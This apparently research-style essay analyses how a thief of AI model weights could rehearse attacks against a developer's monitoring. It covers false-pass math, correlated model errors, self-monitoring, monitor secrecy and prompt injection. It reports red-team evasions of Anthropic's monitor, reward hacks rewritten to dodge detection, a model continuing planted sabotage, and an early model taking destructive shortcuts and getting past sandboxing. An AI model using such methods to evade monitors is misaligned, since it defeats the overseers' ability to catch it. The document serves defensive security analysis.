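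Such lessons can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker without a copy again starts with q = 1%, but nobody ever shuts him out. Each time he fails, the developer studies the attempt and closes a tenth of the remaining gaps. His chance is 1% on the first try, 0.9% on the second, 0.81% on the third, and so on. Even with unlimited tries, he succeeds only about 9.5% of the time, because the developer closes gaps faster than the attacker finds them. When a thief fails in private, the developer closes no gaps, so q stays at 1% and 500 tests give the thief the same 99.3% chance as before.

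Anthropic has learned from real failures in this way. During early internal use of Mythos Preview, it saw the model gain access it shouldn't have had and take destructive shortcuts. Anthropic then added training tasks that brought out such behaviour and penalised it, and believed that the gap in its training had been an important cause. After the security-test incidents of 2026, it hardened the environments in which it trains and tests models, and set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. It could make these changes because the failures had left records in systems that it or its partners controlled. If they had happened on a thief's computers, Anthropic would have had nothing to investigate.

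Meanwhile the thief learns from his own failures, so the gap between his knowledge and the developer's grows with every test. Anthropic says it is more likely to put a well-staffed team on a major problem it has observed than on rare failures with no clear route to a serious incident. This is a sensible use of people's time, but a long period without incidents could lead a developer to move staff away from the weakness a thief is studying. The developer can replace some of the missing feedback by using a red team, people or models who look for weaknesses, though it has to guess which plans the thief would try.

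### What still protects the developer

Some defences don't depend on noticing anything suspicious. A limit on how fast data can leave a network applies to every transfer, whether or not the person or model behind it has practised. Anthropic uses such a limit, so copying out terabytes of weights takes longer and is easier to notice. It also requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and rejects operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved networks. If a rule of this kind blocks every route to a harm, q is zero for that harm, and the thief can't find a working plan by practising on the stolen copy.

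Defences that only look similar may offer less protection. A classifier that blocks suspicious actions has to recognise them first, so a thief could practise against an imitation of it. In April Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably get past its sandboxing, its blocking classifiers, or both, because the model had already got past earlier versions of them while doing harmless work. A second employee's approval also adds little protection if that employee approves everything. The developer has to check whether each control relies on a fixed limit or on someone recognising bad intentions.

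Harms that need many acts in the real system also remain harder. Even a well-rehearsed act may have some chance of discovery that the thief can't remove, perhaps because a colleague happens to look at the file. If this chance, p, is 2% per act and independent each time, the developer catches at least one of fifty acts about 64% of the time, and at least one of two hundred about 98% of the time. Practice has greatly reduced p in this case, but the number of acts, n, is large enough that discovery is still likely.

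For deliberately poor safety research, where each act resembles an honest mistake, the 2% might be too high. Coordination is easier to spot. Anthropic expects that a person would probably come across a large piece of harmful information if it spread to hundreds of copies of Mythos Preview over a few days. It also notes that corrupted training data would have to get past later reviews, audits and monitoring, which it expects to be stronger than today's. A thief can't rehearse against safeguards that don't exist yet, and the same applies to an unmonitored copy running inside the company for months. A single quick attack, though, could be over before the developer improves them.

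This calculation applies only if the monitored model has some link to the thief. A model that recklessly deletes files to get past an error hasn't practised on a stolen copy, so the monitor is as likely to notice it after a theft as before. The developer can keep using its old catch rates for mistakes, recklessness and harmful aims that the model acts on alone, but it needs new ones for any attack where a plan tested elsewhere could have reached the monitored model.

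## Evidence from people who could test in private

How far a developer should lower its estimated catch rates after a theft depends on how much private practice actually helps attackers. There appears to be no public case of anyone practising an attack with stolen weights from a leading AI model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, since the developer can't see the practice and may not notice a live attack that works. Even a developer that caught the thief might see only one failed attempt and never learn that the thief had practised.

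Better evidence comes from attackers and testers who could try out their plans in private against other defences. None of them had quite what a thief of model weights would have, so their results apply only partly here.

### Criminals who paid to test malware

An antivirus program checks the files on a computer and blocks any that it recognises as malicious. People who write malware (software designed to do harm) therefore want to know before an attack whether antivirus programs will detect it. They can submit a file to a counter-antivirus service, which tests it against various antivirus programs and reports which ones detect it.

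AVCheck was one of the largest of these services, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. The Dutch police, working with American and Finnish authorities, took it down in late May 2025. The Dutch police said a good service of this kind is essential for malware attacks because it lets criminals enter victims' networks undetected. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, American authorities seized four web domains and the server behind them on 27 May. Investigators had made undercover purchases from the sites, and they alleged in court documents that email addresses and other data connected the services to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' data and demand payment.

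Police who have just closed a service have a reason to stress its importance, and the American claims about ransomware groups were allegations. An earlier case, against the operator of the counter-antivirus service Scan4You, went to trial. The service ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had at least thousands of users. In 2018 a jury convicted the operator and a judge sentenced him to 168 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers and about 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details from American shops. The intrusion cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer used Scan4You while developing Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers and led to more than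 $500 million in fraud losses.

These customers were paying partly for privacy. Legitimate scanning services shared data about uploaded files with the antivirus community and told their users so. Scan4You let people upload files anonymously and promised not to share anything. A malware author who failed a test on a legitimate service could have helped antivirus companies improve their products, much as a failed live attempt helps an AI developer. Scan4You gave him the same feedback without revealing the failure to those companies.

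The trial evidence doesn't show how much testing helped criminals. It connected tested malware to large thefts, but those thefts might have succeeded without the tests. If nearly every serious malware author tested their files, nearly all serious malware would have passed through such a service even if testing was useless. The court found a total loss of $20.5 billion, but that figure doesn't measure how much Scan4You added to the thefts.

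The customers' behaviour is better evidence. Thousands of them used the service, and the developer of Citadel built the service into his malware toolkit, which suggests that checking had become a routine step in producing malware. They could see how their own attacks turned out, and they evidently thought practice was worth paying for.

Malware authors had a large advantage over a thief of model weights because they could test against the real defence. Anyone can buy an antivirus program, and the Netherlands Police point out that counter-antivirus services abuse legal antivirus software. Nobody sells copies of an AI developer's monitor. A malware author whose file passes a test can expect the same version of the same product to miss it on a victim's computer, but a thief whose plan gets past a home-made imitation has less reason for confidence, since the result may be a false pass. The antivirus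 cases therefore show how much practice helps someone with a nearly perfect replica of the defence.

Malware authors also have many potential victims. If a file gets past the antivirus program on one computer in twenty, sending it to a million computers will get it past about 50,000. A plan that gets past an AI developer's monitor one time in twenty will probably get the attacker caught. He has only one developer to attack, and catching him once may be enough for that developer to shut him out and fix the weakness.

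This means that the thief needs more reliable plans than a malware author does, and has to develop them with a worse replica. But it also gives him more reason to practise. A malware author who skips the test and loses his first thousand targets still has the rest, and he can learn from the failure. The thief may not get another try. (The difference is smaller for a model that many companies run, because a plan that fails at one company might still work at another with weaker monitoring.)

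Malware authors were more exposed than a thief of weights would be in one respect, because they relied on an outside service that police could investigate and seize. The AVCheck investigation produced key evidence about the service's administrators and users, and the Dutch police set up a fake login page to confront, warn and deter its customers. A thief who runs a stolen model himself needs no such service, so police would have to find him another way, perhaps through the theft or through computers he rents.

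### Guessing passwords with and without the file

Passwords allow a more exact comparison, because published figures exist for guessing both in view of the defender and in private. For guessing in view, the current US government standard is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B, 2025). Its section *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires a server to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account, though agencies may set a lower limit.

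That limit does nothing against someone who has stolen the server's password file. A well-run server stores only hashes of the passwords, which are the results of a calculation that is easy to do forwards and impractical to reverse. The thief guesses a password, calculates its hash and looks for a match, and he can repeat this as often as his hardware allows. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the same standard, puts attackers' current speed at "many billions of hashes per second". Srinivasan's *ARMOR* (2026) cites a published 2012 rate of 350 billion guesses a second for a cluster of 25 graphics processors attacking NTLM, a fast hash used in Windows.

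A password of eight random lowercase letters has 26^8, or about 209 billion, possibilities. An attacker who gets 100 guesses at the login page has about a one-in-two-billion chance of finding it. At the 2012 rate, a thief with the file could try every possibility in about 0.6 seconds, because his failed guesses don't count toward the server's limit.

Real passwords are often easier to guess than random letters. According to Gadget Review's *Gaming GPUs Can Crack Your Passwords In Minutes*, the security company Kaspersky analysed 231 million leaked passwords and found that gaming hardware could recover 60% of them within an hour if a server had stored them with MD5, another fast hash. Most of those passwords might have survived 100 guesses at a login page. (They would not all have done so, since some people choose passwords that are among the first an attacker would try.)

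A thief of model weights can't expect gains on this scale. Every entry in a password file has a right answer that a thief will find with enough time, but a monitor may have no gap to find. A guessed password that matches the hash will also work at the login page unless the owner has changed it, whereas a plan that works on the replica may fail on the real system.

Testing an attack plan is also slower than guessing a password, though this protects the developer less than it might seem. A password guess takes a tiny fraction of a second, while an AI agent may need many minutes to carry out a plan. If each private test takes ten minutes and the thief has enough hardware to run a hundred at once, he can do 600 an hour, or 5,000 in a little over eight hours. He could never try 209 billion possibilities at that speed, but he wouldn't need to if one plan in a thousand works.

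Defenders of passwords slow the thief down by using hashes designed to be slow, such as bcrypt. Hive Systems, a security company, tested twelve modern graphics cards against bcrypt, and TechSpot reports that a password of eight lowercase letters would have taken them three weeks to crack. The 2012 figure of 0.6 seconds came from different hardware, but the gap shows how much a defender can change by making each test slower. An AI developer has no obvious equivalent once the weights are stolen, because the thief decides what hardware the copy runs on.

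NIST also recommends adding a secret key to the calculation and storing it separately from the password file. Someone who steals the file without the key can't practically guess the passwords, however fast his hardware. A monitor that runs on a separate model, with separate instructions, is a little like this key, because someone who steals the monitored model doesn't get it. But he doesn't need an exact copy of the monitor, as a password thief would of the key. An imitation that is nearly right could still be very useful for choosing among plans.

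Srinivasan tested a weaker kind of secret. His system makes a series of simple changes to each password before hashing it, and keeps the series for each account in a separate store. The attacker in his test knew which kinds of change were possible but not which ones the server had used. On 1,000 accounts, this attacker needed about 89 times as many checks as without the system. The attacker still recovered every password, using some simulated logins to settle ambiguous cases. The test made this easier by drawing all the passwords from a limited pool that the attacker was searching.

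Hiding how a monitor works might similarly make more work for a thief without stopping him. But a thief of weights would find it harder to check his guesses than the password thief, who could test guesses about the hidden changes against the file he had stolen. The weights contain nothing that would confirm a guess about the monitor, so he would need confirmation from another source or from a live attempt.

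### Attacks on Anthropic's monitor

Anthropic's April figures are closer to the case of a monitored AI agent. A METR employee worked alone as a red team for three weeks, looking for ways past Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use. METR published its account in March 2026. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic considered none of the new weaknesses as severe as the ones it already knew about.

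Anthropic gave results for two versions of the monitor, an older one that gave its verdict straight away and a newer one that writes out its reasoning first:

| Kind of attack | Flagged by the older monitor | Flagged by the newer monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium-effort strategies devised by people | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Best strategy devised by people | about 0% | about 0% |
| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
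| Attacks by people in a separate internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The medium-effort row counts strategies, not single attacks, so "5 of 10" means five strategies mostly failed to get past the monitor. The newer version of the monitor did better against these strategies but no better against the best one. It also flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, so the best strategy was flagged no more often than normal work, even though the same monitor caught most of the other attacks. Practice is worthwhile for an attacker when the best plan works this much better than the average one.

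The tester had access that a thief would lack, so the exercise was an imperfect test of rehearsal. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes what appears to be the same exercise. A tester worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, with instructions to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to start an unauthorised AI deployment without getting caught. He could try attacks on the real monitor, mostly the older version, and adjust them based on the results. A thief with the weights would have to build an imitation of the monitor first, but could spend more than three weeks on the work and employ more than one person.

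The figures also don't show how much of the tester's success came from practice. Knowing how the system worked may have been enough for some of it. The attacks that got past the older monitor but not the newer one involved no practice against either. To isolate the effect of practice, Anthropic would have needed a comparison group with the same knowledge but no chance to test, which the exercise didn't have.

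The "about 0%" figure also covers only the automated monitor's first stage. A researcher at a later stage can't review a record that the first stage never flags, but a colleague checking the code or an ordinary security system could still notice the attack. Anthropic did not run adversarial attacks through the whole process. The chance of catching the best strategy in real use could therefore be higher than the table suggests.

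The model's attacks were much less successful than the best human one. The testers gave the model varying amounts of detail about the best strategy, and the monitor still flagged 14 of 15 cases. Knowing a strategy evidently doesn't mean a model can carry it out. A person who constructs an attack by hand can check every detail, while a model has to turn a description into a long series of actions or messages, any of which may reveal the attack. A leaked description of a weakness is therefore less dangerous than the best human result implies, at least when a model of this ability uses it.

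But 15 cases is a small sample, and they may not be 15 separate attacks, because Anthropic grouped them by how much detail the model received. Even if they were separate and independent, the true share of attacks that get past the monitor could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 32%. The result is also a poor guide to what a thief could achieve with the weights, because he could watch the copy fail, see which step gave it away, change his instructions and run it again. Private practice is useful for turning a plan that works in principle into one the model can execute.

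Anthropic measured the effect of repeated tries more directly in the stress test of its training monitoring mentioned earlier. The test used records of reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Before any rewriting, the monitor reliably detected all the hacks. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite the records to make the monitor less likely to notice the hacks. With one rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the level at which Anthropic would have treated it as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 rewrites over ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below that level.

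This comparison is better than the one in the METR exercise because only the number of tries and the feedback changed, while the attacker, the monitor and the starting material stayed the same. It can't show how much each change mattered, however, and a thief would probably have the extra tries but not the real monitor's reasoning. Anthropic tested one component of its training monitor, not the system that watches agents at work. Editing a record of past actions may also be easier than getting a model to act that way in a live session. The monitor may still flag a hack below the threshold some of the time.

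The 40% of hacks hidden after 50 tries is close to the 39.5% chance calculated earlier for a thief with 50 private tests when one plan in a hundred works, but this is a coincidence. That calculation assumed independent tries, whereas Mythos Preview learned from one round to the next, and some of the hacks still detected after 50 rewrites may be impossible to disguise. The calculation therefore can't be used to predict that the model would hide 99% of the hacks after 500 tries.

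## What stolen weights do not reveal about the monitoring

In both exercises, the attacker practised on Anthropic's real monitoring software. A thief who has only the weights must build an imitation, and the real monitor would catch some of the plans that get past the imitation. The earlier figure of a 99.3% chance of success after 500 private tests assumes that it would catch none of them.

### What the thief has and what he must guess

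With the stolen weights, an attacker can calculate exactly how likely the monitored model is to produce any given output from any given input. He has to guess the rest of his replica of the monitored system or find it elsewhere.

A thief may not know the right input, and a plan that his copy of the model carries out in an invented workplace may fail in the real one. Developers also have trouble imitating real work. To make its tests harder for a model to recognise as tests, Anthropic now lets the AI model that runs its audits use copies of real internal code and records of real staff sessions. The company thought this probably made some tests more realistic but had not measured by how much. A thief without that code and those records would find it even harder to imitate real work.

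Stealing the Mythos Preview weights would also not have given a thief the monitor, which ran on Opus 4.6 in April. A thief might get both sets of weights if Anthropic kept them behind the same controls. Opus 4.6 was in public use, but practising through Anthropic's own service would leave records.

An attacker with the weights of Opus 4.6 would still need the monitor's instructions and the threshold at which it flags a record as suspicious. Such settings make a large difference to what the monitor flags. On ordinary internal traffic, the older of Anthropic's two versions flagged 0.3% of records, and the newer one, which reasons first, flagged 1%. On 69 test records in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden side task, the older version flagged 70% and the newer one 93%. However, on seven records of reckless or risky behaviour, the older version flagged six and the newer one five.

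A developer that can't afford to have a model read everything checks a sample instead. Someone who knows the size of a random sample still doesn't know whether their own session will be in it.

The later stages are harder to imitate. In April, the filter for false alarms discarded 95% of the records that the monitor flagged after reading both input and output, and only the most worrying of the rest reached a researcher. Whether a person sees a particular record may therefore depend on what else the company's agents did that week, which a copy of the software would not show. Anthropic tested this stage by adding five records of staged attacks to a day's traffic, and four were forwarded. A researcher's judgment of such a record will also depend partly on whether it fits what they know about their colleagues' projects.

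Replicas also go out of date. Anthropic regularly changed the filter without checking how each change affected the share of real cases that got through. Its August report lists Opus 4.8 for some of the checks that Opus 4.6 did in April. If the developer also replaces the monitored model, even the replica's copy of that model, which was exact, becomes an approximation.

Weights can contain information about the monitoring if the training text describes it. Anthropic left details of its monitor's weaknesses out of the public report to keep them out of future search results and training data. But a later model could have learned from the public version that Opus 4.6 was the monitor. Weights would probably reveal more if the developer had trained the model to avoid the monitor's flags, because the model's habits would then reflect what the monitor tends to flag.

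### How false passes mislead

Suppose an attacker considers 10,000 plans, and 100 of them (1%) would go unnoticed by the real monitoring. His replica of the monitoring passes all 100, but it also wrongly passes 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 plans. He can't tell the 100 plans that would work from the 198 that wouldn't, so the one he picks has about a 34% chance of success.

In general, if a share q of plans would work and the replica wrongly passes a share e of the rest, the chance that a passing plan works is

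q / (q + (1 − q) × e)

With q = 1%, reducing e from 2% to 0.1% raises this chance from 34% to 91%. The replica with e = 2% judges 98% of all plans correctly, but two out of three plans that pass on it would fail. Bad plans outnumber good ones by 99 to 1, so even a 2% error rate lets through more bad plans than good ones.

| Share of plans that work (q) | e = 10% | e = 2% | e = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
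| 10% | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.1% |

Better monitoring is worthwhile when the thief's replica gives false passes. A thief with a perfect replica can make up for a tenfold cut in q, the share of plans that would evade the real monitoring, by testing ten times as many plans. With a flawed replica, testing more plans produces more good passes and more false ones in the same proportion. Suppose the replica wrongly passes a share e of the bad plans. If q falls from 1% to 0.1% while e stays at 2%, the chance that a passing plan will work falls from 34% to 4.8%, and more testing on the same replica won't raise it.

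The developer also sees some live failures that perfect practice would have prevented. In the 34% case, the monitor catches the thief's first live attempt about two times in three. If no plan can work, a perfect replica would reject all 500 plans he tests, but one with e = 2% would pass about ten, and he might try one of those live. He can't easily measure e, because checking the replica against the real monitor requires a live attempt.

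But a poor replica is still far better for the thief than none. It raises his chance from 1% to 34%, and it makes an attack worthwhile if the gain is about twice the loss from being caught, instead of 99 times. A slow response by the developer would help him further. If staff act only after the fifth catch, and his plans succeed or fail independently, he has an 87% chance of success within five attempts. (Independence is generous to him here, since five false passes that exploit the same flaw in the replica would all fail together.)

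Repeating a test doesn't expose a false pass if the imitation monitor is wrong in the same way each time. Suppose the real monitor has an instruction to look for a certain kind of file access and the imitation doesn't. A plan that passes only because of this difference will pass on the imitation every time, so the thief may become very confident in a plan that will fail against the real monitor.

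Searching for the best plan makes this problem worse. Suppose the replica gives every plan a suspicion score, equal to the real monitor's score plus a random error, and the thief keeps the plan with the lowest score. Its score is lowest partly because the plan really is inconspicuous and partly because the error happened to lower it. If real scores and errors follow independent bell curves of equal width, only half of the plan's apparent advantage over the average plan is real, on average. If the error curve is twice as wide, only a fifth is real. Testing more plans makes the winner look better, but the average real share of its advantage stays the same.

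The thief may do even worse if he keeps revising one plan until it passes the replica. He can't tell a revision that exploits a mistake in the replica from one that would fool the real monitor, so he will keep both. The finished plan may then work much better against the replica than against the real system.

Anthropic's two versions of its monitor give some idea of how common false passes would be for a thief whose replica was nearly right. The older version can stand in for the replica and the newer one for the real monitor. The older version missed 30% of the 69 hidden-task records and the newer one missed 7%. Even if the older version had also missed every record that the newer one missed, only about 23% (7 in 30) of the records that got past the older version would get past the newer one. For the medium-effort strategies in the METR exercise, the same reasoning gives at most half. Having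 the monitor reason first was therefore enough to turn many passes into failures.

The METR tester's best strategy, however, got past both versions, although he had practised mostly against the older one. One strategy is weak evidence about how well plans transfer from a replica to the real monitor, but it shows that a plan can get past a replica by exploiting a weakness the real monitor shares.

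### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The formula above assumes that the replica passes every plan that works. If it passes only a share s of them, the chance that a passing plan works becomes

q × s / (q × s + (1 − q) × e)

If the replica's misses are independent of the real monitor's, then s equals e and the result is q, so the thief has learned nothing about which plans the real monitor would miss. Practice helps him only if s is larger than e, meaning that the replica and the real monitor tend to miss the same things. If he has to use a different model as a stand-in for the monitor, how much practice helps depends on how similar different models' mistakes are.

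Different language models' mistakes are more alike than chance would explain. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

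Using a monitor from another company might not help much. Kim and colleagues found that, other things being equal, two models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

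These percentages don't translate directly to monitoring. An exam question has several wrong answers, but a monitor either flags an attack or misses it, so two monitors that miss the same attack have made the same mistake. The thief needs to know whether the two monitors miss the same attacks.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models' mistakes are. They compared the models' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance, given their accuracy. Accuracy has to be taken into account because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. If this also holds for monitoring,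 a strong monitor may miss fewer attacks, but another strong model may be better at predicting which ones it misses.

Later work gives a rough idea of how much the thief could gain. Tieman and Markou (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026) collected open-ended answers from 38 models. They measured how similar each pair's writing was with a compression program, because two texts with shared patterns compress better together. They also tested whether the models in each pair failed together on ten separate benchmarks. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance, and 1 means that whenever either model is wrong, both give the same wrong answer. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

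Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of plans and share their misses to the same degree as the models in the exam results. At 0.167, about 29% of the plans that get past one would also get past the other, and at 0.086, about 17% would. If their misses were unrelated, 1% would. On this rough calculation, a thief whose stand-in is unlike the real monitor has more than half the chance of success he would have with a similar one, and he is still far better off than without a replica. The exam results can't show whether real monitors share their misses to this degree.

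An experiment on fact-checking comes somewhat closer to a monitor's work, because the models had to read evidence and judge it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four models from three families the same evidence about 300 claims. A 9-billion-weight model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-weight model from the same family judged 156 correctly, largely because it abstained far more often. The two must therefore have differed on at least 30 claims. A thief who used one model to stand in for the other would often be wrong about when the other gives a verdict.

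But using a different family didn't reliably produce independence either. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which one model checks other models' findings before a program derives a verdict. Replacing the checking model with one from another family did not make the procedure's verdicts more independent of the single judge's. So neither a developer nor a thief can tell how well a model will imitate the monitor just from whether the two come from the same family.

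None of these studies compared monitors watching an agent. Their questions also weren't written to get past a particular model, while attack plans are selected for that, so models could fail on the same plans more or less often than they failed on the same questions. Tieman and Markou argue that agents should be compared as complete configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, although their experiment covered only the models. Their argument fits the results for the two versions of Anthropic's monitor. After Anthropic changed how the monitor worked, many attacks that had got past it no longer did.

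### When a model monitors copies of itself

In the notation used earlier, a monitor's verdict is also an output y that depends on weights w and an input x, which includes the monitor's instructions and the record it judges. When Opus 4.6 monitors Mythos Preview, a thief with the Mythos Preview weights has neither the monitor's w nor its full x. If Mythos Preview monitored its own copies, the thief would have w and need to guess only x.

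The attacker's replica of the monitoring would still be imperfect, since he would not know the monitor's instructions, the threshold, the sampling or the habits of the human reviewers. But he would no longer have to rely on a different model making mistakes similar to the monitor's. If he also got hold of the instructions, he could reproduce the automated verdicts almost exactly.

Some developers may already have arrangements like this. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI built the monitor for its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor reads sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. If any of those agents also ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a thief who stole that model would have the weights of both the agent and its monitor.

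A developer might accept this risk because its best model may also be its best monitor. Suppose a model that monitors its own copies misses only 0.5% of plans, while an older, separate monitor misses 2%. Without a theft, the same-model monitor is four times safer. Now suppose a thief can imitate the same-model monitor with e = 0.1% but the separate one only with e = 5%. A plan that gets past the thief's replica then has an 83% chance of getting past the real monitor if the developer uses the same model, and a 29% chance if it uses the separate one. The developer's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks a theft is.

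Using the same model as the monitor may have a drawback even if no weights are stolen. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A monitor might likewise be less likely to notice problems in actions it would have taken itself.

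Deliberate leniency would be more worrying. Anthropic ran a few small tests of situations in which a misaligned model, acting as a monitor, might deliberately overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It found nothing concerning but warned that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that Opus 4.6 had done most of the grading. A thief would benefit from either kind of leniency, because a copy of the same model would probably show it too.

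### How much the secrecy is worth

Keeping the monitor's details secret increases e. In the example with q = 1%, a thief who lacks the monitor's instructions might have e = 2% and a 34% chance of success. If documents describing the monitor let him reduce e to 0.1%, his chance rises to 91%. Secrecy can therefore greatly lower a thief's chance of success while it lasts, even though it doesn't change which plans the monitor would catch.

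But someone who can steal a closely guarded set of weights may be able to steal documents too. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) study how developers could protect the know-how behind their models. They point out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while know-how is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts they consulted considered human spying and weaknesses in staffing and procedures highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of ability.

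RAND's report covers techniques for building better AI systems, so applying it to monitoring is an inference. But a developer probably keeps its monitor's instructions, thresholds and test results in similar places to those techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company that judged its weights to be the likelier target could reasonably protect them at the fourth of five security levels and its know-how only at the second. If the developer also protects information about its monitor at the second level, a thief who got past the protection on the weights could probably have stolen that information too.

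The model itself could also be a source of information about the monitoring. Anthropic says it occasionally gives Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access, which increases the risk of exposing sensitive data. What a model reads during a session doesn't change its weights, but a model that copied itself out might also take notes or files. Developers disclose some details themselves, as Anthropic did when its public report named the monitoring model and described the stages of review. This lets outsiders assess the safety argument but also leaves a thief less to guess.

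On the other hand, a thief may get the weights and nothing else. To protect know-how, RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people and systems hold all of it. In a company that did this, an intruder who reached the servers with the weights might find no monitoring code there. Even stolen documents can't describe changes the developer makes later, and some knowledge may never have been written down, such as which odd-looking actions a reviewer has learned to ignore.

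Anthropic expected its protections to be only "somewhat less effective" if a competent adversary or an earlier Claude model that knew the relevant details planted instructions in Mythos Preview's training data. It thought such an attack very unlikely. The calculation here gives a larger effect because it assumes that a thief can use the details to improve a replica and then test plans on it, a case Anthropic was not considering. A developer that doesn't know whether the thief also has the documents could average the two cases. If it thinks they are equally likely, a plan that passes on his replica has about a 62% chance of working.

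## How a rehearsed plan could reach the monitored model

A plan that works on a stolen copy doesn't harm the developer until someone acts on it in the developer's own systems. The attacker can carry it out himself, try to pass it to the monitored model, or hope the model comes up with the same plan on its own. However much he practises elsewhere, the last step in each case has to happen where the developer may be watching.

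The calculations so far assumed that an attacker could get any plan to the monitored model. Suppose that a plan has a 91% chance of working once the model has it, but the attacker has only a 40% chance of getting it there without anyone noticing. His overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.91, or about 36%, and more practice on the plan could raise it to at most 40%. He can use his stolen copy of the model to test how it would respond to a message, but not whether the message would arrive or who else would read it.

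### An attacker who acts directly

An insider, or an intruder with stolen login details, may not need the monitored model to do anything for him, but its weights can still help him if it reviews changes to something he wants to alter. Anthropic, for example, has a Claude model check proposed code changes for errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. In April that model was Opus 4.6. Someone with its weights could privately study how it responds to different code changes. He would only need it to miss a problem, which may be easier than getting it to help.

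But an attacker can learn little about the other obstacles from a copy of the reviewing model. People also review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, and automated tests check that changes don't break basic security rules. Only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and staff with privileged cloud access have to log in again every hour. These controls are weaker against people who already have legitimate access. Anthropic says its protections for weights were not designed to stop insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

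Harm that a person does directly is mostly a matter for ordinary security, since the oversight-based safety argument concerns what the model does. Attacks on the monitoring are an exception. If an insider weakens the monitor, it is also less likely to catch the model's own harmful acts, so the developer's old estimate of p is wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

### Text that the model reads

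An outsider who wants the model to carry out his plan has to get text into its input. An agent reads files, web pages and messages that other people wrote, and it may follow an instruction planted in them as if it came from the user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The attacker changes part of the input x but not the weights w. His copy is therefore a good guide to how the model will react if he can reproduce the rest of x.

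The planted text also leaves evidence, since a monitor that reads the model's inputs can see it and it stays in the logs for later review. How much this helps is uncertain, because Anthropic had not extensively tested whether some kinds of user input would make its monitor more likely to miss harmful actions.

The model would also have to keep the plan secret, which current models are bad at. Anthropic gave several models a password and told them never to reveal it, then had an AI investigator try to extract it. None of the recent models could reliably keep the password secret over long conversations. In one of the hidden-task tests mentioned earlier, Mythos Preview went unnoticed only about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

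Anthropic warned that these tests might be unrealistically hard because they put the secret in the prompt, where the model may be more likely to mention it than if it had a hidden aim of its own. A thief's plan that arrives as text would also be in the prompt, so the low success rates are more relevant to such a plan than to the hidden aims Anthropic had in mind. But the rates are averages over tasks that Anthropic chose, and a thief would choose the plan that his copy of the model conceals best.

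It is less clear whether the model would go along with such a plan. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a record of AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, and asked it to continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 did. This suggests a model may carry on with something it would not have started. But the record presented the sabotage as the model's own earlier work, and an outsider who can only plant a document usually can't change the model's record of its own actions. In a separate experiment, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test, and the model's cooperation with harmful standing instructions rose modestly. Ordinary tests may therefore understate how often it would cooperate in real use.

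Rehearsal could also reduce how much the model has to think inside the developer's systems. Models do better on complex tasks when they write out their reasoning, which Anthropic's monitor can read. According to thezvi's summary, the August report argues in part that the model would have to think about the harmful plan a lot to succeed even once, and so would get caught at least once. If a thief and his copy have already done most of the thinking, the monitored model may only have to follow steps. It would still need to reason whenever something differed from the rehearsal, such as a missing file or a refused permission, and a thief who had to guess what the developer's systems looked like would probably have got many details wrong.

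### Plans planted in training data
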